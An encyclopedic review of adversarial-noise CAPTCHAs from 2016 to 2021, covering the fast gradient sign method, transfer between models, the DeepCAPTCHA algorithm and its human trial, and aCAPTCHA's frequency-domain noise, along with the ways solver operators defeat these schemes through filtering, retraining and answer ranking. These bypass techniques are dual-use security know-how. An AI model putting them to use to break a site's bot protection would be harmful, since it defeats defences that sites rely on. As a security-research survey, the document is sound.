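# Adversarial-example CAPTCHAs and how automated solvers adapted to them

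## Background to 2016: CAPTCHAs, learned solvers and adversarial examples

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that websites use to tell people from programs. It should be easy for people and hard for programs, and the best-known form asks the visitor to type a few distorted letters. An adversarial CAPTCHA includes a perturbation, a small change to the image's pixels computed so that a neural network misreads the image but a person still reads it correctly. Researchers began publishing such designs in 2016, and some companies later used them on live websites. Operators of solvers, the programs that answer CAPTCHAs automatically, responded by cleaning the images, retraining their models on them or switching to other models.

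The site issues the CAPTCHA and adds the perturbation, and the solver operator runs the program that answers the CAPTCHA. The site is the defender, although it borrows its methods from papers in which the person who perturbs an image is the attacker.

### What the test is for

The theory of CAPTCHAs goes back to *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues. Its first example is an online poll from November 1999, in which the news site Slashdot asked readers which university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, students at MIT wrote their own, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032. Sites that can't tell programs from people also let programs open free email accounts in bulk or try passwords until one works.

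Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. Its security depends on an open problem in artificial intelligence, so anyone who writes a program that passes has also solved that problem. In 2003, reading distorted text was such a problem. The definition also requires the code to be public, and it assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the test works except for the random numbers used in each challenge. By this standard, an adversarial CAPTCHA has to withstand adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their method or retrain in response. A scheme that works only if the site keeps its method of computing perturbations secret would not meet the definition.

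### How a solver learns to read

Solvers of around 2011 worked in stages. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, collected 11,000 challenges from each of 15 schemes used by popular websites and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to type in the answers. Their tool, Decaptcha, cleaned each picture, cut it into pieces that held one character each, and passed the pieces to a classifier, a program that had learned from labelled examples which shapes go with which letters. It broke 13 of the 15 schemes. The choice of classifier hardly mattered, and one of theirs could learn a set of 500 CAPTCHAs in 20 seconds on a desktop computer. Cutting up the picture was the hard part, so site designers ran the letters into one another. Decaptcha could not reliably cut up the two schemes it failed to break, Google's and reCAPTCHA's.

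Crowded letters did not protect sites for long. In *The End is Nigh*, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues combined cutting and reading into one step. Their program scored every plausible way of cutting a picture and kept the combination that gave the most recognisable letters. Without tuning for individual schemes, it solved between 5.33% (Yahoo) and 55.22% (Baidu's 2013 version) of challenges. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page for the 2011 paper that its attack techniques and design guidelines are obsolete.

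In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google (2013) fed the whole image to a single neural network without cutting it up first. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, an engineer shows it a labelled image, uses a cost function to measure how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the cost. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the cost with respect to each weight. The engineer repeats this many times over the whole training set.

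The Google network gives one probability distribution for the length L of the string and another for the character S at each position. For an image X, the probability of a particular string s of length n is

P(s | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X).

In an idealised example from the paper, the house number is 175. The network gives probability 0.9 to length three and 0.9 to each of the three correct digits, so "175" scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The edge of a door looks a little like a fourth digit, so "1751" gets about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a version for CAPTCHAs of up to eight characters, using a set of images "in the order of millions". It correctly transcribed 99.8% of the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text in a test on 100,000 images. Some of the team worked on reCAPTCHA, and an outsider would presumably have found it much harder to get so many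 labelled challenges.

After this result, crowding letters together no longer protected sites. But an end-to-end network, which goes directly from pixels to answer, has a gradient with respect to the pixels as well as the weights, and sites could use that gradient to alter an image so that the network misreads it.

### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept a trained network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a wrong label of their choice. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a model misclassify them. An adversarial example is targeted if the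 attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

The search was slow, since it meant solving an optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the cost function. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the cost. The method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the cost. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of ε = 0.25 made one type of neural network misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could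 still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. On a colour photograph, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed a large network's answer.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the image may change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common ways to measure that change. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, so an L0 limit allows large changes to a few pixels. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. The fast gradient sign method works within an L∞ limit. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these matches human perception perfectly,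 so a CAPTCHA site has to test with people whether they can still solve the altered images. Carlini and Wagner also note that the fast gradient sign method was designed for speed and does not find the smallest change that works. A site that has to produce many images may accept larger changes in exchange for speed.

### Why small changes add up

A toy model shows where the effect comes from. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model sees one strong feature, equal to y, and gives it weight 1. It also sees 100 weak features, each equal to 0.1y, and gives each of them weight 0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. For y = +1 the clean score is

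1 × 1 + 100 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 1 + 1 = 2,

which is safely positive. Now shift every feature by 0.25 against the label, as the fast gradient sign method would. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.75, and each weak one from 0.1 to −0.15. The score becomes

1 × 0.75 + 100 × (0.1 × −0.15) = 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75,

and the answer is wrong. The strong feature on its own would still have given the right one. The damage comes from the hundred weak features, each of which moves the score by only 0.025, because all of them push the same way. If each feature moved by 0.25 in a random direction instead, the pushes would mostly cancel. The score would typically move by about 0.35, and the model would almost never err. The weights stay fixed in this calculation, a condition that ends once the solver operator retrains.

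Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that if a linear model has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, changing each input by up to ε can move the score by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even when the limit on each pixel's change stays the same, and the CAPTCHA words that the Google network read had 8,000 pixels (200 by 40). They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to explain their mistakes. The linear model shows how small changes can accumulate, but it is probably too simple to fully explain why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's response bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

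### Transfer

All of this assumes that whoever computes the perturbation has the network's weights, which is called white-box access. A site does not have the solver's weights (the black-box case), so it depends on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to mislead another.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer between networks in the first paper on the subject. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained small networks on each. The smallest distortion that fooled one network every time also fooled a network of a different shape, trained on the same half, in 26.2% of cases. It fooled a network of the same shape trained on the other half in only 5.9%. When they increased the distortion from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the two figures rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors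 in under 3% of cases. A site that has to fool an unknown network therefore needs more distortion than one that has the network, and people have to read through the extra distortion.

Transfer also depends on the kind of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that at least 49% of the examples computed on one neural network also fooled another that they had trained on different digits. When they compared several kinds of model, the neural network was the hardest to mislead, misreading between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model produced them. So a site would do best to compute its perturbations on a network that resembles the solver's. Untargeted examples are enough, because any wrong answer fails a CAPTCHA. This helps the site because targeted examples transfer poorly. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*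 (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which they did not transfer between network architectures at all.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so perturbing an input in a direction that harms one model tends to harm the others. When two of their quite different networks both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

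### The site as attacker

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, describe a reversal of roles in which the site attacks the programs that attack its CAPTCHAs. Since the site cannot see the solver, it trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on that model and relies on the perturbation also fooling the solver. The site makes the challenges itself, so it can generate as many correctly labelled text images as it likes for training.

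In other respects, a site that serves CAPTCHAs is worse off than the attackers in the original literature. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports that 84.24% of its adversarial examples fooled a remote commercial network, although the attackers knew nothing about the network's weights or training data. They could, however, send it images and train a substitute on the labels it returned. A site cannot query a solver this way. It sees solvers' answers only mixed with people's answers. The site also has to move first. In the usual experiment, the victim network stays fixed while the attacker works on it. A site has to send out its image, and the solver operator can then alter that image in any way before the solver reads it.

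The simplest defence for a solver's operator is to transform the image before recognition by filtering, thresholding or compressing it. Purification goes further by using a learned model to rebuild a clean-looking image. Shi and colleagues judge that input transformations are easy to bypass for someone who can see the whole model, but can protect well against someone who cannot, such as the site. The operator can also train the solver on perturbed images with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training. In 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut a network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples computed on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time.

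The site also has to generate challenges quickly. *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!* (Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2017) presents noise designed to survive filtering and calls for a method fast enough to produce "possibly millions of challenges per second". A slow search for the best perturbation is unlikely to be fast enough.

### Measures of security and usability

The main measure of security is the solver success rate, the share of challenges that a solver answers correctly. A text challenge counts as solved only if the whole string is correct. A solver that reads each of five characters correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets about 95% of the strings. If a perturbation lowers its accuracy to 43% per character, it gets about 1.5% of them. Accuracy per character can therefore make a perturbation look much weaker than it is, while the success rate for whole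 strings can hide how much the solver still reads. Solvers may also skip challenges, so Bursztein and colleagues report coverage, the share of challenges a solver attempts, separately from precision, the share of those attempts it gets right.

The maximum acceptable success rate for solvers is a matter of convention. An early design goal was for programs to succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts. Bursztein and colleagues thought this too ambitious, since random guesses can succeed, and counted a scheme as broken once a solver reached 1%. Osadchy and colleagues set the limit at 1.5% and noted that other researchers had chosen values from 0.6% to around 5%. At 1.5%, a solver gets through about once in 67 tries, so the limit protects a site only if it also restricts how often each visitor may try.

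A solver operator can avoid the recognition problem by paying a human solving service, which passes CAPTCHAs to people and returns their answers. In *The End is Nigh*, Bursztein and colleagues remark that manual labour is cheaper than rebuilding their solver. Perturbations won't stop these workers if ordinary visitors can still read the CAPTCHA.

The human success rate, the share of challenges that people answer correctly, was never 100%, even before anyone added adversarial noise. Bursztein and colleagues cite optimistic estimates of 95 to 98% for the payment company Authorize's scheme and 72 to 75% for reCAPTCHA. A perturbed CAPTCHA therefore needs to be compared with its own clean version, since a rate of 90% could be a loss on one scheme and a gain on another.

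Usability also depends on how long a CAPTCHA takes people to solve. Von Ahn and colleagues set no time limit in their formal definition, but they add that a CAPTCHA that takes people a long time is probably useless. Automated solvers must be fast too, because most sites require an answer soon after they show the challenge. Early versions of the solver in *The End is Nigh* could run for nine hours on one 12-letter CAPTCHA. The attack in *A simple generic attack on text captchas* took less than 15 seconds on average on an ordinary desktop computer, and solved between 5% and 77% of the challenges, depending on the scheme.

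## DeepCAPTCHA, 2016 to 2017: noise designed to survive filtering

A perturbation does little to protect a site if the solver's operator can remove it with an ordinary image filter. Osadchy and colleagues designed DeepCAPTCHA to address this problem. They posted a first version of their paper in March 2016 and published the full account in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2017. In DeepCAPTCHA, the visitor sees a perturbed photograph of an object and picks the matching picture from a small set. The noise is meant to fool a neural network even after filtering, so they call it immutable adversarial noise. They credit Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis with independently suggesting adversarial images for CAPTCHAs as a general concept.

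### How filters removed ordinary adversarial noise

Osadchy and colleagues began with the two best-known ways of computing adversarial noise, the slow optimisation search of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method. They perturbed 1,000 images each from the MNIST digits and ImageNet 2012, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Then they filtered the perturbed images and counted how often the network classified them correctly again.

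Thresholding, a very crude filter, was enough to remove the noise from most of the digits. It makes each pixel fully black or fully white, depending on which side of the middle brightness it falls. This undid the optimised noise on 95% of the digits and the fast-gradient noise on 97.6%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a black pixel can rise to at most 0.25 and a white one can fall to at most 0.75. Both stay on their own side of 0.5, so thresholding restores the original digit almost exactly. To survive thresholding, a perturbation would have to move pixels by more than half of the full range, which would make the digits hard for people to read.

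Blurring and smoothing worked less well. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) had recovered more than half of their adversarial digits with a Gaussian blur, but test error rose by 3%. Osadchy and colleagues recovered 62.7% of the optimised examples with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. They concluded that two-colour images are a poor source of adversarial examples. Plain black letters on a white background are two-colour images, and Osadchy and colleagues built their CAPTCHA from photographs instead.

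Thresholding does not work on colour photographs, because it destroys the picture along with the noise, but a median filter does. It replaces each pixel with the median of the 5-by-5 square around it, which removes isolated specks and keeps larger shapes. This filter restored the true label on 60.81% of the fast-gradient photographs and 16.2% of the optimised ones, both far above the 1.5% that Osadchy and colleagues allow a solver.

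| Noise | Images | Average time per image | Success in fooling the network | Undone by the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Digits | 3.83 s | 20% | 95% |
| Fast gradient sign | Digits | 0.07 s | 100% | 97.6% |
| Optimisation | Photographs | 120.94 s | 85.2% | 16.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | Photographs | 0.33 s | 97.8% | 60.81% |
| Immutable noise | Photographs | 1.01 s | 100% | 0% |

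The optimised noise survived filtering better on photographs, but it took two minutes per image to generate. Osadchy and colleagues had to cap the iterations, and the capped search often failed to reach the class they wanted.

The DeepCAPTCHA paper gives two reasons why fast-gradient noise is so easy to remove. The noise is small, and it looks much the same across an image and from one image to the next, rather like the random specks that median filters were designed to remove. The paper also reports that the method often causes a photograph to be misclassified only into a similar category, for example as a "cellular telephone" instead of a "hand-held computer". In a CAPTCHA that asks for a matching picture, a solver that makes this kind of mistake may still choose the right answer.

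### The algorithm step by step

Osadchy and colleagues set four requirements for the noise. It must fool the target network at least 98.5% of the time to meet their 1.5% limit. No efficient filter or learned model should be able to remove it. It must be small enough that people can still recognise the picture, and the site must be able to compute it fast enough for live traffic. Challenges also must not repeat, so the site needs a constant supply of new photographs.

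Their algorithm for meeting these requirements is a loop inside another loop:

1. The site takes a photograph whose true class it knows and picks a different class at random, the deceiving class d. It also sets a confidence level p, which was 0.8 in the experiments, and a step size ε, which started at 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.
2. It moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the network favour the deceiving class: x ← x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, d)).
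3. It repeats step 2 until the network assigns the photograph to the deceiving class with confidence of at least p.
4. It applies a 5-by-5 median filter to a copy of the perturbed photograph and gives the copy to the network. If the network does not see the true class, the site stops and uses the unfiltered version in the challenge.
5. If the network does see the true class, the site raises ε by 5 and runs steps 2 and 3 again.

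The formula differs from the ordinary fast gradient sign method in two places. The cost J now measures how far the network is from answering d, where the original measures how far it is from the correct answer. The site therefore subtracts the step, because it wants that cost to fall. (The printed pseudocode, if taken literally, would get stuck at step 5, since the photograph has already reached the deceiving class and the inner loop would not run again. The accompanying text makes clear that it should.)

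The filtered copy passes the check in step 4 as long as the network misclassifies it, even if the filter changes the label. In the paper's example, the network classifies the original image as a Shetland sheepdog with a confidence of 0.67. It classifies the perturbed image as a tandem bicycle with a confidence of 0.98, and the filtered copy as a chain-link fence with a confidence of 0.15.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) independently developed the repeated, targeted step in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Their version aims at the class the network considers least likely because, with 1,000 categories, untargeted methods can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Osadchy and colleagues had the same concern. Kurakin and colleagues also clip the image after every step so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value.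 The DeepCAPTCHA algorithm has no such clip. Its ε limits only the size of each step, so the total change can grow until the filter fails. Osadchy and colleagues write that the gradual increase keeps the noise at an acceptable level, but the printed algorithm sets no maximum, so only a trial with people can show whether the result is still readable.

Osadchy and colleagues judged that their method met all four requirements, but it was far slower than their own target. It took 1.01 seconds per image on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, so a site would need about a million such cards to produce a million challenges per second. A site could prepare challenges in advance, but it would have to discard them whenever it changed its network.

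### Twelve pictures and 472 participants

The visitor sees a large perturbed photograph above a set of small clean pictures, each from a different class. One of them is a different picture of the same kind of object, and the visitor has to click on it. Osadchy and colleagues chose pictures over typed answers because many objects have more than one name and typing would tie the test to a language. The site draws the wrong answers at random from the other classes, excluding the one the noise is designed to make a classifier choose.

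In a live system, the site would collect fresh photographs from the web and delete each original after perturbing it, so that an attacker could not find the original and compare it with the perturbed version. Because these photographs would have no labels, the site would label them with its own network and keep only those the network classified with high confidence. For the trial, Osadchy and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which are already labelled.

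The DeepCAPTCHA researchers recruited 472 people through Microworkers, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them ten challenges with 8, 12, 16 or 20 possible answers. The participants answered correctly 89.18% of the time with 8 answers, 86.67% with 12, 79.98% with 16 and 74.37% with 20. Their average time rose from 6.04 seconds with 8 answers to 9.66 seconds with 20.

More answer choices make guessing harder but also make the test harder for people. If each challenge has m choices, a bot guessing at random has a (1/m)ⁿ probability of passing n challenges in a row. Two challenges with 8 choices give 1/64, or 1.56%, just over the limit of 1.5%. Two challenges with 12 choices give 1/144, or 0.7%. Osadchy and colleagues therefore recommend 12 choices and two challenges per visit.

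The DeepCAPTCHA paper defines a CAPTCHA as usable if people pass more than 75% of the time and take no more than 15 seconds on average. It concludes that a test of two 12-answer challenges qualifies. At 86.67% per challenge, the pass rate for two is 75.1%, barely above the threshold, and the average time of 15.32 seconds is slightly over the limit. The 86.67% figure comes from 990 answered challenges, so it has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. That puts the pass rate for two challenges anywhere between 71% and 79%.

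Osadchy and colleagues also removed 182 of the 4,720 answers before computing these rates. They dropped very slow answers and whole sessions in which a person got at most one in ten right, assuming that such people had ignored the instructions or clicked at random. Counting all 182 as failures would lower the success rate over all versions from 82.57% to about 79%. The lack of a comparison with clean photographs is a more serious problem. Some people will fail to match a photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed even without noise, so the trial cannot show how many of the errors the noise caused.

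### Filters, other networks and stored noise

For the security tests, Osadchy and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and the network behind it, and who can see every challenge. The attacker lacks only the clean source photographs.

Osadchy and colleagues first tried seven filters on 1,000 perturbed photographs, choosing the best settings for each. Non-local means, which averages patches that look alike, did best, recovering the true class on 0.3% of the photographs. Wavelet denoising and a Laplacian filter recovered it on 0.2%, a Gaussian filter and circular averaging on 0.1%, and plain averaging and the median filter on none. The median filter's zero follows from the noise-generating algorithm, which does not stop until that filter fails. The other six results are more informative because the site had not checked its noise against those filters. However,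 all seven filters are fixed formulas. Gu and Rigazio had already trained a network to turn adversarial images back into clean ones, an early form of purification, but Osadchy and colleagues did not test such a network on their own noise. They dismissed the approach because one can compute new adversarial examples against the cleaning network and the classifier together. A site can do this only if it knows which cleaning network the solver uses.

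The researchers then tested the photographs on networks that had played no part in computing the noise. The site's network, CNN-F, recognised 55.2% of the clean photographs and none of the perturbed ones. Three other networks recognised 55.6% to 60.5% of the clean photographs and at most 0.1% of the perturbed ones. The accuracy of a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, fell from 23.99% to 0.5%. Targeted examples usually transfer poorly, but here the noise succeeded if the other networks simply missed the true class.

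The choice of networks limits what one can conclude from these figures. The networks were all trained on the same photographs. AlexNet dates from 2012 and has nearly the same design as CNN-F, and the other two come from papers of 2013 and 2014 or resemble networks described there. Osadchy and colleagues argued that the classifiers known to resist adversarial examples, such as those based on radial basis functions, could not handle 1,000 categories. The scheme would therefore be secure until someone trained a robust classifier at that scale.

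DeepCAPTCHA's designers devised an attack, noise approximation, specifically for their own scheme. The attacker collects many photographs of lions, for example, and computes the noise that makes the network classify each one as a rooster. If the network classifies a challenge image as a rooster and lion is one of the possible answers, the attacker subtracts each stored lion-to-rooster noise in turn and checks whether the network now classifies the image as a lion. With 1,200 stored photographs per class and 12 possible answers, this takes up to 14,400 attempts per challenge.

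The attack works if noise computed on one lion photograph resembles noise computed on another. It succeeded on 3 of 1,200 lion photographs, or 0.25%. On handwritten digits, where one "1" looks much like the next, it succeeded every time when the noise had made the network read a "1" as a "2", and the first stored noise was enough in 90% of cases. Osadchy and colleagues therefore advise sites to use only categories whose members vary a good deal, though their evidence for photographs comes from a single pair of categories. The attack also requires long preparation. Computing the roughly 1.2 million noises for one source class, at 1.01 seconds each, would take two weeks on the graphics card used in the study.

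### A bot needs to rank only twelve answers

Osadchy and colleagues counted a bot as successful only if its network ranked the true class first among all 1,000. The bot's real task is easier because it only has to choose among 12 pictures. It can compare its network's scores for those 12 classes and click on the picture with the highest. The deceiving class scores higher still, but the site leaves it out of the answers, so the bot can't choose it. The tests may therefore understate what a bot could do. This is an inference from the design, since Osadchy and colleagues did not test such a bot.

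A short calculation gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Suppose the noise pushes the true class down to rank r among the 1,000, with the deceiving class at rank 1. The bot answers correctly if none of the 11 wrong answers ranks above the true class. The site draws those 11 at random from the 998 remaining classes, and r − 2 of these rank higher, so the bot's chance is roughly

(1 − (r − 2)/998)¹¹.

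A bot would solve 91% of challenges if the true class always ranked 10th (r = 10), and 32% if it always ranked 100th (r = 100). The published tests would have counted both cases as failures. To pass two challenges in a row more than 1.5% of the time, a bot has to solve 12.2% of single challenges, compared with 8.3% by guessing. It would reach that rate even if the true class always ranked about 170th.

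How far the true class falls depends on the attack. *FDA* (2019) criticises the usual practice of counting only changed labels, because attacks aimed at an unlikely class can leave the original label with a comparatively high probability. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) measured the fall on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the attacks it tested was the repeated fast gradient step towards the least likely class, which closely resembles the DeepCAPTCHA loop. For each cut-off K up to 100, it measured the share of photographs whose original class had dropped out of the top K. For this attack, the area under the curve of that share against K was 0.66 on CaffeNet, a network about as old as those in the DeepCAPTCHA tests. The share can only fall as K grows, so at least about a third of the photographs must still have had their original class in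 the top 100. On the more modern ResNet-152 the area was 0.43, so more than half of the photographs did.

These figures do not apply directly to DeepCAPTCHA. Mopuri and colleagues limited each pixel's change to 10 and did not check the result against a filter. DeepCAPTCHA keeps adding noise until the median filter fails, which may push the true class much further down the ranking. On the other hand, Mopuri and colleagues had full access to each network they attacked, and a site usually has no such access to the solver. Recording the scores of the 12 offered classes in each challenge could settle the question.

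### Retraining and the claim of an upper hand

Osadchy and colleagues write that "the defender has the upper hand" when an operator tries to retrain a solver on perturbed photographs. They argue that the operator has to pay people to label the photographs correctly, because the noise fools the solver. The site already knows the correct labels, so it can cheaply retrain its own network in the same way and compute new noise against the result.

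Osadchy and colleagues tested the claim by retraining the network over five rounds. In each round, they generated 2,000 perturbed photographs against the current network, added them to a pool, and trained the network further on a mixture of clean and perturbed photographs. The retrained networks still misclassified 92.3% of perturbed photographs from earlier rounds on average, and 87% at best. They misclassified every photograph when the noise was computed afresh against the retrained network. The researchers also combined the networks from all the rounds into a committee that added up its members' scores. The committee misclassified 98.9% of photographs with fresh noise computed against the latest network alone. A similar committee had done much better on handwritten digits in earlier work by Uličný and colleagues, where the error fell to 35.5%.

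On old noise, the solver's error of 92.3% means that it read 7.7% of the photographs correctly, and the best network read 13%. Both rates exceed the limit of 1.5% per photograph that Osadchy and colleagues applied to filters and other networks, so by that standard retraining broke the scheme wherever the site kept its old noise. A visitor has to pass two challenges, which the solver would do only 0.6% of the time by recognition alone. But a bot that fails to recognise a photograph can still guess among the 12 answers. This raises its chance per challenge to 0.077 + 0.923/12, or about 15%, and its chance of passing both to 2.4%. With the best network, it passes both 4.1% of the time.

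The retraining also used only 10,000 photographs, in five rounds of 2,000. That is ten for each of the 1,000 categories, whereas ImageNet has more than a thousand clean training photographs for most categories. A determined operator could use far more, and the experiment did not measure how much further the error would then fall.

The argument about labels also has a weakness, because an attacker can get them more cheaply than by paying people to look at challenges. Osadchy and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the network in full. Such an attacker can run the algorithm on labelled photographs from a public collection and produce as many correctly labelled adversarial examples as the hardware allows. Osadchy and colleagues did this in their retraining experiment. The attacker needs human labels only if the site keeps its network or its method secret, and a CAPTCHA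 as von Ahn and colleagues define it should not depend on such secrecy. Even when the network is secret, people are no longer the only source of labels. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) retrained a solver on labels from a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The site's own labels may also be wrong, because in a live system they would come from its network's classification of the clean photographs.

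The site has one advantage over someone who perturbs a portrait before posting it online. It keeps issuing new photographs and can put new noise on each, whereas the portrait cannot be changed once posted. The 100% error for fresh noise is a best case, because Osadchy and colleagues computed that noise against the same network they then tested. A real site would have to guess when the solver's operator had retrained, on what data and with which design, and then rely on the noise transferring from its imitation to the real solver. The researchers did not measure how much of the protection would remain after that transfer.

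In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective perturbations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit DeepCAPTCHA for testing countermeasures to its noise and for its study with people. But they class the noise as computed against a known recogniser, and warn that success against a fixed recogniser does not establish robustness against an informed solver. Generating fresh noise can also take more steps with each round of retraining. When Litman and Hajaj (2026) retrained a newer network five times in *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, the average number of steps needed to fool it with random deceiving classes rose from 42.87 in the first round to 62.22 in the fifth.

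## Perturbed text, patches and transferable noise: the proposals of 2018 to 2021

DeepCAPTCHA used photographs because thresholding easily removes adversarial noise from two-colour images. But text CAPTCHAs were still the most widely deployed, and between 2018 and 2021 several groups tried to protect them with noise that a solver could not simply filter out. Another group stayed with photographs but pasted conspicuous patches onto them instead of adding subtle noise.

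### Why text is harder to protect than photographs

A solver needs only the shapes of the characters to read a text CAPTCHA. It can therefore discard colour, shading and background, which removes much of the adversarial noise, but it can't do this with a photograph without losing information it needs.

Shi and colleagues measured how much of the noise disappears. They trained LeNet, a small network for reading digits, on 50,000 strings of handwritten MNIST digits, after which it read 95.87% of new strings correctly. They perturbed the strings with four existing methods. The saliency-map method changes the most influential pixel, recalculates and repeats. The other three, from Carlini and Wagner, keep the L2, L0 or L∞ distance from the original image small. Each method cut LeNet's success rate to 0%, but only if the solver did not clean the images first.

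| Method | No cleaning | Thresholding | Best filter, then thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0% | 13.93% | 68.99% |
| L2 | 0% | 73.51% | 78.28% |
| L0 | 0% | 1.38% | 32.69% |
| L∞ | 0% | 83.30% | 94.15% |

L0 noise probably resists thresholding best because its few large changes push pixels past the middle brightness. A mode filter, which replaces each pixel with the most common value around it, can still remove these isolated changes.

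Shi and colleagues apparently calculated these percentages by measuring how often LeNet read a single digit correctly and raising that rate to the sixth power, rather than by counting whole strings solved. To two decimal places, 94.15% is 0.99⁶, 83.30% is 0.97⁶ and 73.51% is 0.95⁶. Their preprint gives the string length as four digits, but the published version gives six. A reported success rate of 0.00% could therefore come from a solver that reads up to 19% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

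People cope with adversarial noise better than solvers do. In *A blessing in disguise*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019) asked 77 Mechanical Turk workers to read 450 single characters each, with random noise and fast-gradient noise at eight strengths. As the random noise grew stronger, people made more mistakes, while a text-recognition program remained fairly accurate. With fast-gradient noise, the program failed and people did much better. But once the program thresholded the images, the strength of the fast-gradient noise hardly affected it. Shi and colleagues mention a 2018 study that applied existing methods directly to CAPTCHAs and reported a benefit, but did not consider this kind of preprocessing.

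### aCAPTCHA: noise in the frequency domain

Shi and colleagues' own system, aCAPTCHA, changes the frequencies of a text image instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Slow, low-frequency waves carry the rough shape of a digit, and fast, high-frequency waves carry its edges and fine detail. Each wave runs across the whole image, so changing one of them alters many pixels at once. The version based on the saliency-map method works as follows:

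1. The site applies the Fourier transform to the image.
2. For each wave, it computes how strongly a change would lower the network's score for the correct digit.
3. It rules out the low-frequency waves, so that people can still recognise the digit.
4. It changes the most influential of the remaining waves, along with its neighbours, which speeds up the process.
5. It transforms the image back and repeats these steps until the network misreads the digit.

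The result is a digit with altered edges, and thresholding can't restore an edge that has moved. (The paper describes the central 8-by-8 block of the transformed image as the high-frequency part in one experiment and as the low-frequency part in another, so it is unclear which waves the site left alone.)

Without preprocessing, none of five solvers read more than 0.01% of the strings, even when the site had computed the noise on a different network from the solver's. Applying a filter and then thresholding partly restored the neural networks' accuracy. LeNet reached up to 11.66%, NetInNet 28.88% and MaxoutNet 38.52%, while two older kinds of classifier stayed at 0%. Shi and colleagues stress that these rates are far below those for clean strings. Still, all three networks passed the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues count a scheme as broken, using standard filters and no retraining. The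 version published in 2021 adds two operations, dilation and closing, which thicken strokes and fill small gaps, and reports that they remove more of the noise than the nine filters do.

For the retraining test, the site computed its noise on MaxoutNet. The attacker trained LeNet on digits perturbed with aCAPTCHA's own methods and thresholded all the images. Shi and colleagues do not report how many perturbed images they used, but the attacker did not have to label them, because MNIST digits come with labels. The solver read 21.26 to 28.40% of strings when its training noise came from LeNet and NetInNet, and 39.35 to 48.61% when the noise also came from MaxoutNet, the site's network. The researchers also tried distillation, which trains a network on the graded outputs of another, and thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values. The success rate was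 4.96 to 6.77% with distillation and 7.68 to 12.19% with thermometer encoding.

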